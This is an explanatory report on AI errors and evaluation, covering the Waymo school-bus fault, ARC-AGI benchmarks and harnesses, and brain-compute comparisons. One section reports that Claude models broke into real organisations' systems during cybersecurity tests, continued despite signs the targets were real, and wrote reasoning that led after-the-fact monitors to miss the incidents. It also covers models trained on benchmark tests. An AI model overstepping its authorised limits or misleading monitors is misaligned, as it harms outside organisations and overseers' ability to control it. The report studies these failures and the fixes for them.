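Unlike the software in Tempe, Waymo's software had detected the important fact and acted on it, since the car had stopped or was stopping. But it then gave priority to getting out of the way, which mattered less, much as distance outweighed the need for the car in the car wash question. A person would know that other traffic must stay where it is while a bus has its stop arm out. Waymo corrected the software so that staying put took priority.

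According to NHTSA's recall report, the fault led to 12 traffic citations and no collisions. School officials in Austin counted at least 19 times that Waymo vehicles illegally passed school buses between August and early December, Good Morning America reported. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, but Austin officials reported at least three more violations after the update, according to The Washington Times (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

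A later case went wrong in a different way, because the software asked for the right fact but a person answered incorrectly. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with no passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), says that the car asked a remote assistant in Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

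BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer accidents involving pedestrians. Waymo's safety chief told The Robot Report that its cars had "twelve times fewer" injury crashes with pedestrians, which is about the same as 92% fewer. Even if these figures are right, a serious fault in how the cars handle school buses would hardly change them, because stops for school buses are a tiny part of all driving. The fault also does not show that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers overall.

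### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during security tests. Each test asked a model to break into a fictional organisation's machine and find hidden information. The instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other, and the internet connection was open. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look.

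Anthropic first said, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that the models had mistaken live systems for part of the exercise, though they sometimes recognised that a system was real. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models to behave as intended. In September, Anthropic revised this view and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they had written. It now blamed the models' biased reasoning, which favoured readings of the evidence that let the task continue, and their recklessness, meaning a willingness to take harmful actions to complete the task.

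One way to separate missing context from disregard of limits is to supply the missing fact and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did this by editing the records of the tests and running the models again from chosen points. The three models behaved differently:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target and was reachable. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Missing context therefore explains a good deal here, although the model almost never checked its assumption.
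- **An internal research model** tested whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped. This may have been luck, because in most reruns it carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, while its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Other copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence separately, judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's reasoning clearly did so for only about 1%.

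When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that its target was a real system raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. These signs did not change its actions, and it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns. It abandoned its original route every time only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

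Missing context can therefore explain how the Mythos 5 incident began, but not why the model continued. The results also do not show that it knowingly broke a limit, since it mostly stopped when told the truth plainly, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. According to Anthropic's July account, a human participant who had to go to the same lengths would likely have realised that this was no longer just a test.

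These findings come from the models' own developer, which relied heavily on other language models to classify the results. METR has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic has also reported a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The problem has lessened in newer models but persists. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so the 30% rate may not apply to real systems.

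### Why unfamiliar errors can cost more

Organisations have had a long time to learn where people go wrong. Schneier and Sanders mention casinos that rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they do one task for too long, and hospital staff who write on a patient's limb so that surgeons operate on the right one. Such checks take little effort because they cover only the mistakes people tend to make.

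Reviewers can miss errors in places where they don't expect them. Suppose clerks make 10 errors in every 1,000 forms and reviewers catch nine. A model makes only four in the same number of forms, but reviewers catch just two because they are looking for the mistakes a clerk would make. Twice as many errors then get through, even though the model makes fewer than half as many as the clerks.

Reviewers also treat clumsy or hesitant work as a warning sign, but a language model's wrong answers may be neither clumsy nor hesitant. Its explanations can even mislead an automated reviewer. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat the setting as simulated. Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in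 a letter that the earliest of the three incidents in Anthropic's first report went undetected for roughly three months.

Copies of one system can also fail together. If each of 3,000 drivers independently has a 1% chance of blocking a junction on a given day, about 30 will. If 3,000 cars run the same program, and each day there is a 1% chance that it makes every car block a junction, then on most days none will and occasionally all 3,000 will. The average is 30 a day in both cases, but a city can cope with 30 blocked junctions much more easily than with 3,000. In practice, copies meet different situations and do not all fail at once, but all 3,067 Waymo vehicles had the school bus fault. Hospitals that buy the same X-ray network also get the same shortcuts. Using a different model as a reviewer helps less than one might hope, because different models share many of their errors.

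Identical copies also have an advantage, because one correction can reach all of them. Waymo updated its whole fleet in under two weeks, but nobody can correct every human driver who passes school buses.

### Human-like errors or new checks

One of two responses Schneier and Sanders suggest is to make models' mistakes more like human ones, so that existing checks catch them. Developers who train models on human ratings could penalise mistakes more heavily when people find them harder to understand.

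Raters can penalise only the mistakes they notice, so this training might remove the absurd errors, which are easy to spot, and leave the plausible ones. It might also reduce accuracy. Blurring the pictures made an image classifier's errors more human-like, but it also made the classifier less accurate. Human-like errors can be just as harmful as absurd ones. The safety driver in Tempe made a familiar human error, and Uber, which had cut its crews from two people to one a few months earlier, had no effective check against it.

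Their other response is to design checks for the ways machines fail. A model does not get tired or annoyed, so a user can ask it the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers. This works when errors vary from one attempt to the next. GPT-5 got the car wash question right seven times out of ten. If that is its true rate and its answers are independent, the majority of five answers will be right 84% of the time. But if a model is right only 30% of the time, under the same assumption of independence, the majority of five will be right only 16% of the time. For the 33 models that never answered correctly, taking the majority would probably make no difference.

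Waymo's engineers found the school bus fault while analysing a rise in the rate at which the cars passed school buses. This kind of check also suits machines, because a fault in software shared by a whole fleet could show up as a pattern across many drives even if each drive looked like an isolated lapse.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out Anthropic's new rules for outside testers, which address how the misconfigured tests went wrong. Testers should confirm that a task can be solved, because models that get stuck often look for a workaround. Testers should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the model does have access, the claim is false and gives it no rule to follow, but the instruction still applies.

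Even a clear instruction may need repeating. In Anthropic's reruns, a reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 immediately 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had received, but 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since. Anthropic now also asks testers to monitor each run live and end it if the model goes outside its limits, which does not depend on the model remembering those limits.

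## What has repaired the failures, and what has not

Clearer instructions and live monitoring can limit the harm a model does, but they do not change the model. Developers have tried to reduce the errors themselves by training on more varied data, building larger models, letting models reason before answering, giving them tools that check their work, and training them on failures people had already reported.

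### Puzzles with a new rule each time

To find out whether a repair works beyond the cases it was made for, researchers need to test the model on tasks it has not practised. The longest record of such tests comes from ARC, the puzzles that LeGris and colleagues used to compare human and machine errors. In each puzzle, the solver works out a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids.

The original 2019 set is now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles take more steps to solve. People take about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first set. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten untrained people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and at least two solved it.

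When ARC-AGI-2 came out, ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, reported scores of 0% for language models that answered without reasoning first and single-digit percentages for reasoning systems. By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 per puzzle. Two months later, Google announced a score of 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Data, size and time to think

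Varying the data works by making a shortcut fail during training, as the repainted photographs did for texture. But developers can vary only what they think to vary. Adversarial training has the same limit, as KataGo's later losses showed.

More data can also raise a model's score without making it better at unfamiliar tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation explains how in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A model generates puzzles in the style of the test and solves them, a program verifies the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most test puzzles resemble something in the training data. The foundation believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it.

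A larger model can store more facts and finer patterns, which helps when a failure comes from missing knowledge, but size alone did little to improve scores on ARC. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed around 34%. Even in March 2026, the newest models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they had to answer without reasoning.

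Reasoning before answering helped much more. A model that writes out its reasoning can propose a rule, try it on every example and drop it when one doesn't fit. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first models to show this improvement clearly on ARC-AGI-1. Developers train such models through reinforcement learning, which here means rewarding whatever reasoning led to a correct answer.

A model solving an ARC puzzle can check its rule against the puzzle's examples. Nothing in the car wash question would show a model that it had forgotten the car, which may be why some models got the question wrong even after working through it in writing.

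### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. She can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody tells her what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

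The score for a level compares the model's number of actions, a, with h, the number that a typical successful player needed on a first attempt:

level score = (h / a)²

If people need 10 actions and the model takes 20, it scores 25% on that level. A model that takes fewer actions than people earns a small bonus, which can offset a weaker level in the same game. Later levels count for more. In a seven-level game, the first is worth 1/28 of the total and the last 7/28. The official score is an average over 55 games that ARC Prize keeps private.

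At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model that finished only the first level of every seven-level game, as efficiently as people, would score 3.6%, so Opus 4.6 had made very little progress. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. The score reflects both levels finished and efficiency, so 62.7% is not the share of games Astra won. A model that finished every level but took 26% more actions than people on each one would score about the same.

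ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. A score of 100% therefore represents efficient play by people who finish the games, and an average person would score much less.

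### What the harness threw away

A harness is the software that shows a model each screen, passes on its moves and controls what information is kept from earlier turns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after each action, leaving only the moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. As a result, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every turn.

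OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the messages that had been dropped, a method it calls compaction. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about one-sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger effect on the private games. The foundation ran Astra on those games with both its Standard harness and a "Provider Adapter" that uses OpenAI's context management.

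| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact, Astra did almost equally well at every setting. Most of the marks it lost on the Standard harness therefore came from missing context rather than from an inability to work out the games. At "none" the model can still write notes between moves, so the bottom row doesn't show that it managed without any reasoning. A person playing the same game doesn't lose her train of thought after every move, so the Provider Adapter is closer to how ARC Prize tested people.

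ARC Prize still has good reasons to keep the Standard harness. It gives every company's model the same conditions, and the foundation thinks a future general AI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. Astra is far better at this than Sol. It took notes on objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact code that it made up along the way.

Having two harnesses makes it easy to exaggerate progress. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW made the same comparison in its launch coverage, as it acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months.

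Newer models have come out since. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* lists two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, as leaders on a general index. No ARC-AGI-3 score for either seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Tools that catch mistakes

A tool can help a model find errors that its own reasoning would miss. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program. Schema runs the program on the moves so far and compares its predictions with what happened. If they differ, the model has to revise the rules. The model then plans its next moves inside the program, where mistakes don't affect the real game.

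The same GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema and 13.3% with the Standard harness. The higher score somewhat overstates the method's performance, because when a game scored below 80%, Zeng and colleagues reran it at a higher effort setting and kept the better result. ARC Prize has not verified the scores. The public games are also a poor test, because ARC Prize has built a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human games. *Schema* (2026) uses them because the private games aren't available to academic researchers.

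The approach doesn't need a leading model. A team won the first milestone prize in ARC Prize's 2026 competition with a small open model that also plays by writing and running code.

Access to a tool is not enough, though. When Mineault and colleagues asked for an app with three chess endings, the generated code loaded a chess library that could have rejected the impossible positions, but the models didn't use it for that. In a separate session with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the researchers repeatedly pointed out the errors but couldn't get it to change its approach. Astra did much better in a harness with code tools. For the maze with the patrols, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and the guards' movements, and another to check its predictions against the screen.

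### Telling a repair from a patch

The quickest way to deal with a reported failure is to add it to the training data with the right answer. The model may then learn something that applies to other cases, or it may learn only the answer to that one.

Testing a model on new questions with the same structure can show whether a repair is general or only a patch for familiar questions. Suppose that training raises a model's accuracy on a set of well-known trick questions from 10% to 95%, and on new questions with the same structure from 10% to 20%. Only 10 of the 85 points have carried over, so the repair is mostly a patch. If accuracy on the new questions had risen to 80%, the repair would be mostly general. For this comparison, the two sets must be equally hard before training, and the developer needs scores from both before and after.

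ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of the game TR87 from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with and without the harness.

Variants must differ in more than their colours or names. ARC-AGI-3 treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as their two separate solutions combined.

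A model can also pass new variants by applying what it learned too broadly, such as by recommending driving for every trip. Minimal pairs, like the two versions of each CORE-100 scenario, detect this because a small edit reverses the right answer.

A model cannot have memorized the answers to a test written after its training, but the test may still resemble material it was trained on. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The game is a sequel, and much of the advice written about the first game probably still applies.

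Keeping test items secret has a similar purpose. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models, gave secret tests more weight in its index "to prevent gaming". Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě* reports that Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight after a later revision. This suggests that the models had trained on the old tests, but the fall could also have come from the many deliberately ambiguous tasks in the revised index.

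Occasionally a model's output reveals some of what it was trained on. Models receive ARC puzzles as numbers, each standing for a colour. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Both were correct, although the prompt didn't mention ARC or its colour code. The model had clearly seen ARC data, but ARC Prize publishes practice puzzles with the same code, so this doesn't mean that the secret puzzles had leaked.

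Astra's result passes some of these tests. The 55 games were private, so it could hardly have memorised solutions, and its context management was not built for one game. Practice on similar games is harder to rule out, because a developer could generate any number of them and ARC Prize does not say whether OpenAI did. Astra's near-human score on SimpleBench suggests that its improvement over older models is not limited to games on coloured grids.

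### Three proposals for what is missing

Some researchers think that these repairs leave out an ingredient that text and rewards cannot supply. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who often says that AI is behind a house cat, argues that the missing ingredient is a model of the physical world learned from watching it. His designs hide part of a video and predict the rest, but not pixel by pixel. An encoder E turns each part into a short list of numbers, and a predictor P tries to get from the visible part x to the hidden part y:

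penalty = distance between P(E(x)) and E(y)

The encoder can then leave out unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. But it could also make the penalty zero by giving every video the same numbers, so training needs a safeguard against this.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) learned in this way from more than a million hours of video and was then trained on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan the movements of robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and it picked up an object and put it somewhere else in 65% to 80% of attempts. This is good evidence that a model can learn something useful about objects from video. However, the tasks were simple, and the results depended on the camera's position. Meta also released a test in which models judge whether filmed events are physically possible, and existing video models scored close to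 chance.

LeCun has since left Meta to start AMI Labs, a company built around this approach. *LeWorldModel* (2026), which he co-wrote, presents a much smaller model with a simpler safeguard, tested on basic control tasks such as pushing a block into place. Neither model shows that better physical prediction would fix the errors in a language model's everyday advice. Training on video of moving cars might help a system answer the car wash question, but video of a shop front won't teach it that the shop may decline to repair tyres.

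*A Community-Driven Vision for a New Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), by Vinay Chaudhri and many colleagues, proposes writing such facts down. It came out of a workshop of more than 50 researchers and calls for a public store of knowledge in a form that software can verify and reason with, built from modules that many people contribute under shared conventions. Lenat's Cyc had a similar aim but was largely the work of one organisation. A public store would spread the labour and let others inspect the contents, but everyday rules would still have just as many exceptions.

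The experiments on hidden constraints give the idea some support, since stating the relevant fact removed most of Llama 4 Scout's errors. But the researchers chose that fact by hand. A system with a store of millions of facts would have to find the right one for a request that doesn't mention it, and many models have already learned the fact but fail to use it. Chaudhri and colleagues offer a plan, but only a working system can show whether it overcomes these problems.

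Mineault and colleagues think the gap lies in what the training data record. Text records what people concluded but little of how they noticed a mistake, changed their minds or decided what to attend to. They propose three additions: data generated from mathematical models of human thinking, records of people at work (such as eye movements and spoken thoughts), and brain recordings made while people perform tasks.

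Mineault and colleagues cite studies in which further training on brain activity improved audio and video models at some tasks, and others in which it made models harder to mislead with adversarial examples. They also surveyed the large brain-recording collections and found that most concern vision and language, which AI systems already handle well. So the successes come mainly from areas where training on brain activity is least needed. Nobody yet knows how much data the harder areas would take. They suggest collecting about 500 hours first, then deciding whether to go further.

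In August 2026 they cited the ARC tests as evidence that people adapt to unknown rules while models struggle even with a great deal of computation. Astra's results made that evidence outdated a month later. They had acknowledged that ordinary AI research might smooth out the unevenness before neuroscience could help, but wrote that the recordings would still be useful for studying people.

### The case from scale and reinforcement learning

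Astra is the strongest argument that no special ingredient is missing. François Chollet, who created ARC, had called language models a dead end toward human-like intelligence. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, by Afifi-Sabet, repeats the claim and adds that no language model has come close on his tests, which is no longer true. The ARC Prize Foundation had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people to learn a game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

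Winograd schemas and ARC-AGI-1 both looked like tests of something that language models lacked. Models that still learn by predicting text, with further training on top, later reached high scores on both. Anyone who now calls a gap fundamental has to explain why it will last when these earlier gaps did not.

This record supports scale combined with reinforcement learning better than it supports scale alone, since the 10,000-fold growth in size barely changed the ARC scores. The combination has had its clearest successes in a particular kind of task. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do well where they have broad knowledge of a subject and answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics, programming and games with a definite end fit that description. Even after Astra's result, ARC Prize pointed out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

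Rewarding a model for meeting unstated requirements is harder, because someone has to notice a requirement before a program can check for it. If a grader also overlooks the car, it will reward the advice to walk. Developers can write scenarios with known answers, as Li and colleagues did, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's near-human result on theirs shows that current methods can achieve a lot. But the same model still failed on most of the traps in SaliTrap.

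## Comparing machines with animals by brain size

LeCun ranks AI behind a house cat in ability, but he has also compared sizes. People who rank machines against animals by size usually start by counting the animal's neurons or synapses (the connections between neurons), or by estimating how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work. They then look for a machine with a similar number, matching synapses to parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and brain activity to FLOP/s (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second).

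The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, a honeybee about a million and a cat about 800 million. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) gives the human count as 86 billion. With gaps this wide, even a crude conversion between machines and brains could show which animal a machine matches, but only if the error in the conversion is smaller than the gaps.

### Moravec's retina

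The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job engineers already knew how to program. He chose the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, which detects edges and movement. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, multiplied three numbers:

100 instructions per detection × 1,000,000 detections per image × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second

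Moravec estimated that matching the retina's processing would take a computer running at 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second, the usual measure of computer speed at the time). The human brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) rates Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS. That is about a thirtieth of the estimate for a whole brain, and Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about that much of his brainpower to chess. The check is loose, since a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded plausible too.

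The retina estimate assumes that brain tissue does about as much computing everywhere as it does in the eye. It also allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He assumed very efficient programs that reproduce the combined function of about a thousand neurons. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls an earlier estimate of 10¹² operations per second, a hundredth of the retina estimate, which he reached by comparing switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits.

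Moravec's chart *Power rating of natural and artificial thinkers* (1998) ranks each animal by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour. In a later version of the estimate, quoted by the Foresight Institute, a personal computer of 2008 about matches the 0.1-gram brain of a guppy. Such a computer has enough computing power to imitate a guppy, but it could do so only if someone wrote the right program.

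Joseph Carlsmith wrote a much longer study in 2020 for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. One of his methods adds up the computation needed to model neurons and synapses in just enough detail to reproduce what a brain can do. It gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for a person, and he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough. He gives less weight to estimates based on the retina, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

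More detailed copies of the brain need far more computation. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes figures from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of 10¹⁸ FLOPS for a network of simple firing neurons, 10²² for one that includes the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ for one that includes their chemistry. These figures are consistent with Carlsmith's, because copying a brain's parts is a different task from matching its performance. But estimates differ by as much as a factor of a trillion, so whether a computer counts as "human-level" depends on which one is used.

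### A cat on a supercomputer

In November 2009, researchers from IBM and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory announced a simulation larger than a cat's cortex, the outer layer of the brain. *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* (Vu, 2009) gives its size as 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses. The simulation ran on a supercomputer with 147,456 processors.

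The label came from dividing the simulation's neuron and synapse counts by those of the human cortex. TechNewsWorld puts the cortex at 22 billion neurons and 220 trillion synapses, which makes the simulation 4.5% of human scale, but these are round numbers. *The Cat is Out of the Bag* (Ananthanarayanan, Esser and colleagues, 2009) describes one version with 1.617 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, or 7% of human scale by neurons and 4% by synapses. The paper also reports that the simulation ran 643 times slower than real time for each hertz of average firing rate, although Vu describes it as near real-time. If the neurons fired once a second on average, simulating one second of activity took almost 11 minutes.

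Henry Markram, who led a rival project called Blue Brain, wrote to IBM's chief technology officer to complain. Burt (2009) quotes him in *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* as saying that the simulation was "not even close to an ant's brain in complexity". Markram argued that anyone with a big enough computer can simulate a billion interacting points. The simulated neurons were points of this kind, without the branches that real neurons use to receive and combine signals, and their synapses were very simple.

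Markram was right about the biology, but his charge of deception is harder to support. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that Dharmendra Modha, who led the IBM work, repeatedly corrected journalists, telling them he had built a "cat-SCALE simulation" and not a cat brain. The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009) reports that he also said the simulation was functionally less powerful than a cat's brain. The prize the work won rewards high-performance computing, and spreading the computation almost evenly over so many processors was a real achievement. Modha's distinction was soon lost, as in the 2011 Scientific American headline *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain, and All of the Cat Brain*.

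More detailed neurons would not have made the simulation behave like a cat. According to Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?*, neither Modha's nor Markram's model had senses or muscles, and the activity in both looked more like sleep or epilepsy than like anything a cat does. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung says in Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* that neither project had a clear criterion for success. Markram had good models of single neurons but didn't know how a cortex connects them, so he connected them at random.

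Seung's best example is the roundworm, which has about 300 neurons. When he wrote, a computer could run a simulation with more neurons than a cat's cortex, but nobody had come close to simulating the worm's whole nervous system. Biologists had mapped the connections between its neurons, but they lacked good models of the individual cells, and the map didn't show which synapses excite the next cell and which inhibit it.

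### Working out the bee

In her 2019 TED talk, Shane said that AI had roughly the computing power of an earthworm, or at most a single honeybee, but she gave no calculation. Eleni Shor, then an intern at Open Philanthropy, made one for the bee in *How Does Bee Learning Compare with Machine Learning?* (2021), published on the forum LessWrong under the name guicost.

Shor needed a task that both bees and machines had attempted, and chose few-shot image classification, which means sorting pictures after seeing one or a few examples of each category. The bee results come from a 2004 experiment by Zhang and colleagues. A bee flew into a maze, saw a sample picture, and then chose among four others: a star-shaped flower, a round flower, a plant stem and a landscape. If it landed on the right one, it got sugar water. Each bee collected about 80 rewards over three days of training, during which the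 right picture was always identical to the sample. In the test that interested Shor, the right picture was a different one from the same category. The bees still chose correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Shor compared the bees with a small convolutional network by Lee and colleagues (2019). After seeing one example from each of five categories, the network labelled new pictures with 72.8% accuracy, against 20% for guessing. The bees' task had one fewer category, so Shor used a simple model of guessing among options to estimate that they would have scored about 55% with five. The network was the least accurate on a list of published networks, and Shor picked it because its accuracy was closest to the bees'.

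Shor then estimated how much computation a bee uses per picture, taking values for a single neuron from near the middle of Carlsmith's ranges and assuming that bee neurons work like human ones.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signals across synapses | 10⁹ synapses × 0.3 firings per second × 10 FLOP | 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s |
| Neurons deciding when to fire | 10⁶ neurons × 10⁴ FLOP/s | 10¹⁰ FLOP/s |
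| Whole brain | sum of the two | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s |
| Part used for the task | about one third | 4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s |
| One picture | five seconds | 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP |

The one-third figure is the share of a bee's neurons in its mushroom bodies, which handle much of its learning and visual processing. The five-second figure is mostly a guess. Ten bees made about two visits each in ten minutes, or one visit every 30 seconds across the group, and choosing a picture must have taken only part of a visit.

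For the network, Shor started from a similar one with 18 layers, which needs about 5 × 10⁸ FLOP for a picture of 112 by 112 pixels. Lee and colleagues' network had 12 layers and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Computation grows in proportion to the layers and the pixels, so it should need

5 × 10⁸ × (12/18) × (32/112)² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁷ FLOP.

Shor's figure is 2 × 10⁷, which makes no difference at this precision. The bee therefore seems to use about 1,000 times as much computation per picture as the network and to get more pictures wrong.

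These figures also provide a check on Shane's comparison. The 18-layer network would need about as much computation as an entire bee brain to classify 26 pictures a second, so the honeybee was a fair comparison for the computing power of a narrow system of the 2010s.

### How far the factor of 1,000 can be trusted

Carlsmith gives wide ranges for the computation in a neuron. Each synapse passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, at 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, and determining when the neuron fires takes 100 to 1 million FLOP/s. A bee uses about 17 times as much computation as the network if every value is at the low end of its range, and about 90,000 times as much if every value is at the high end. The values are unlikely to all lie at the same end, but the two results differ by a factor of more than 5,000, which is larger than the ratio of neurons between a bee and a roundworm, or between a cat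 and a bee.

The comparison depends less on the count of a brain's parts than on the guess about how long a bee takes to decide. Marshall and Barron (2024), in *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, infer from a map of the fruit fly's brain that a bee has fewer than half a billion synapses, not the billion that Shor uses. Halving Shor's number lowers the estimate for the whole brain only from 13 billion to 11.5 billion FLOP/s, because most of the total comes from computing whether neurons fire, which is also the least certain part. But if a bee decides in half a second instead of five, the factor falls from 1,000 to 100.

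The tasks also differ in ways that could have hurt or helped the bees. The bees saw each picture from a distance, at an effective resolution that Shor puts at 20 by 20 pixels, and two of their four categories were flowers that looked much alike. But they collected sugar water during the test as well, so they could have kept learning.

Shor thinks the comparison is unfair to bees, mainly because it covers only one task. The network can only sort pictures. According to Marshall and Barron, a bee uses the same brain to navigate over several kilometres, find flowers, judge which food its colony needs, communicate with other bees and help raise the young. Attributing a third of that brain to sorting one picture therefore overstates how much of it the task uses.

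Carlsmith faced the same problem with human vision and guessed that classifying images uses 0.3% to 10% of the visual cortex. If the same share applied to a bee's mushroom bodies, the factor of 1,000 would fall to between 3 and 100.

The network and the bees also differed in their training before the test. Lee and colleagues had trained their network on many sorting problems of just this kind. The bees had practised only matching identical pictures, and they extended this to categories without further training. Shor concludes that bees learn from far fewer examples than machines do, and that this may be their most important advantage. The calculation omits this advantage because it includes only the computation used for answering, not for learning.

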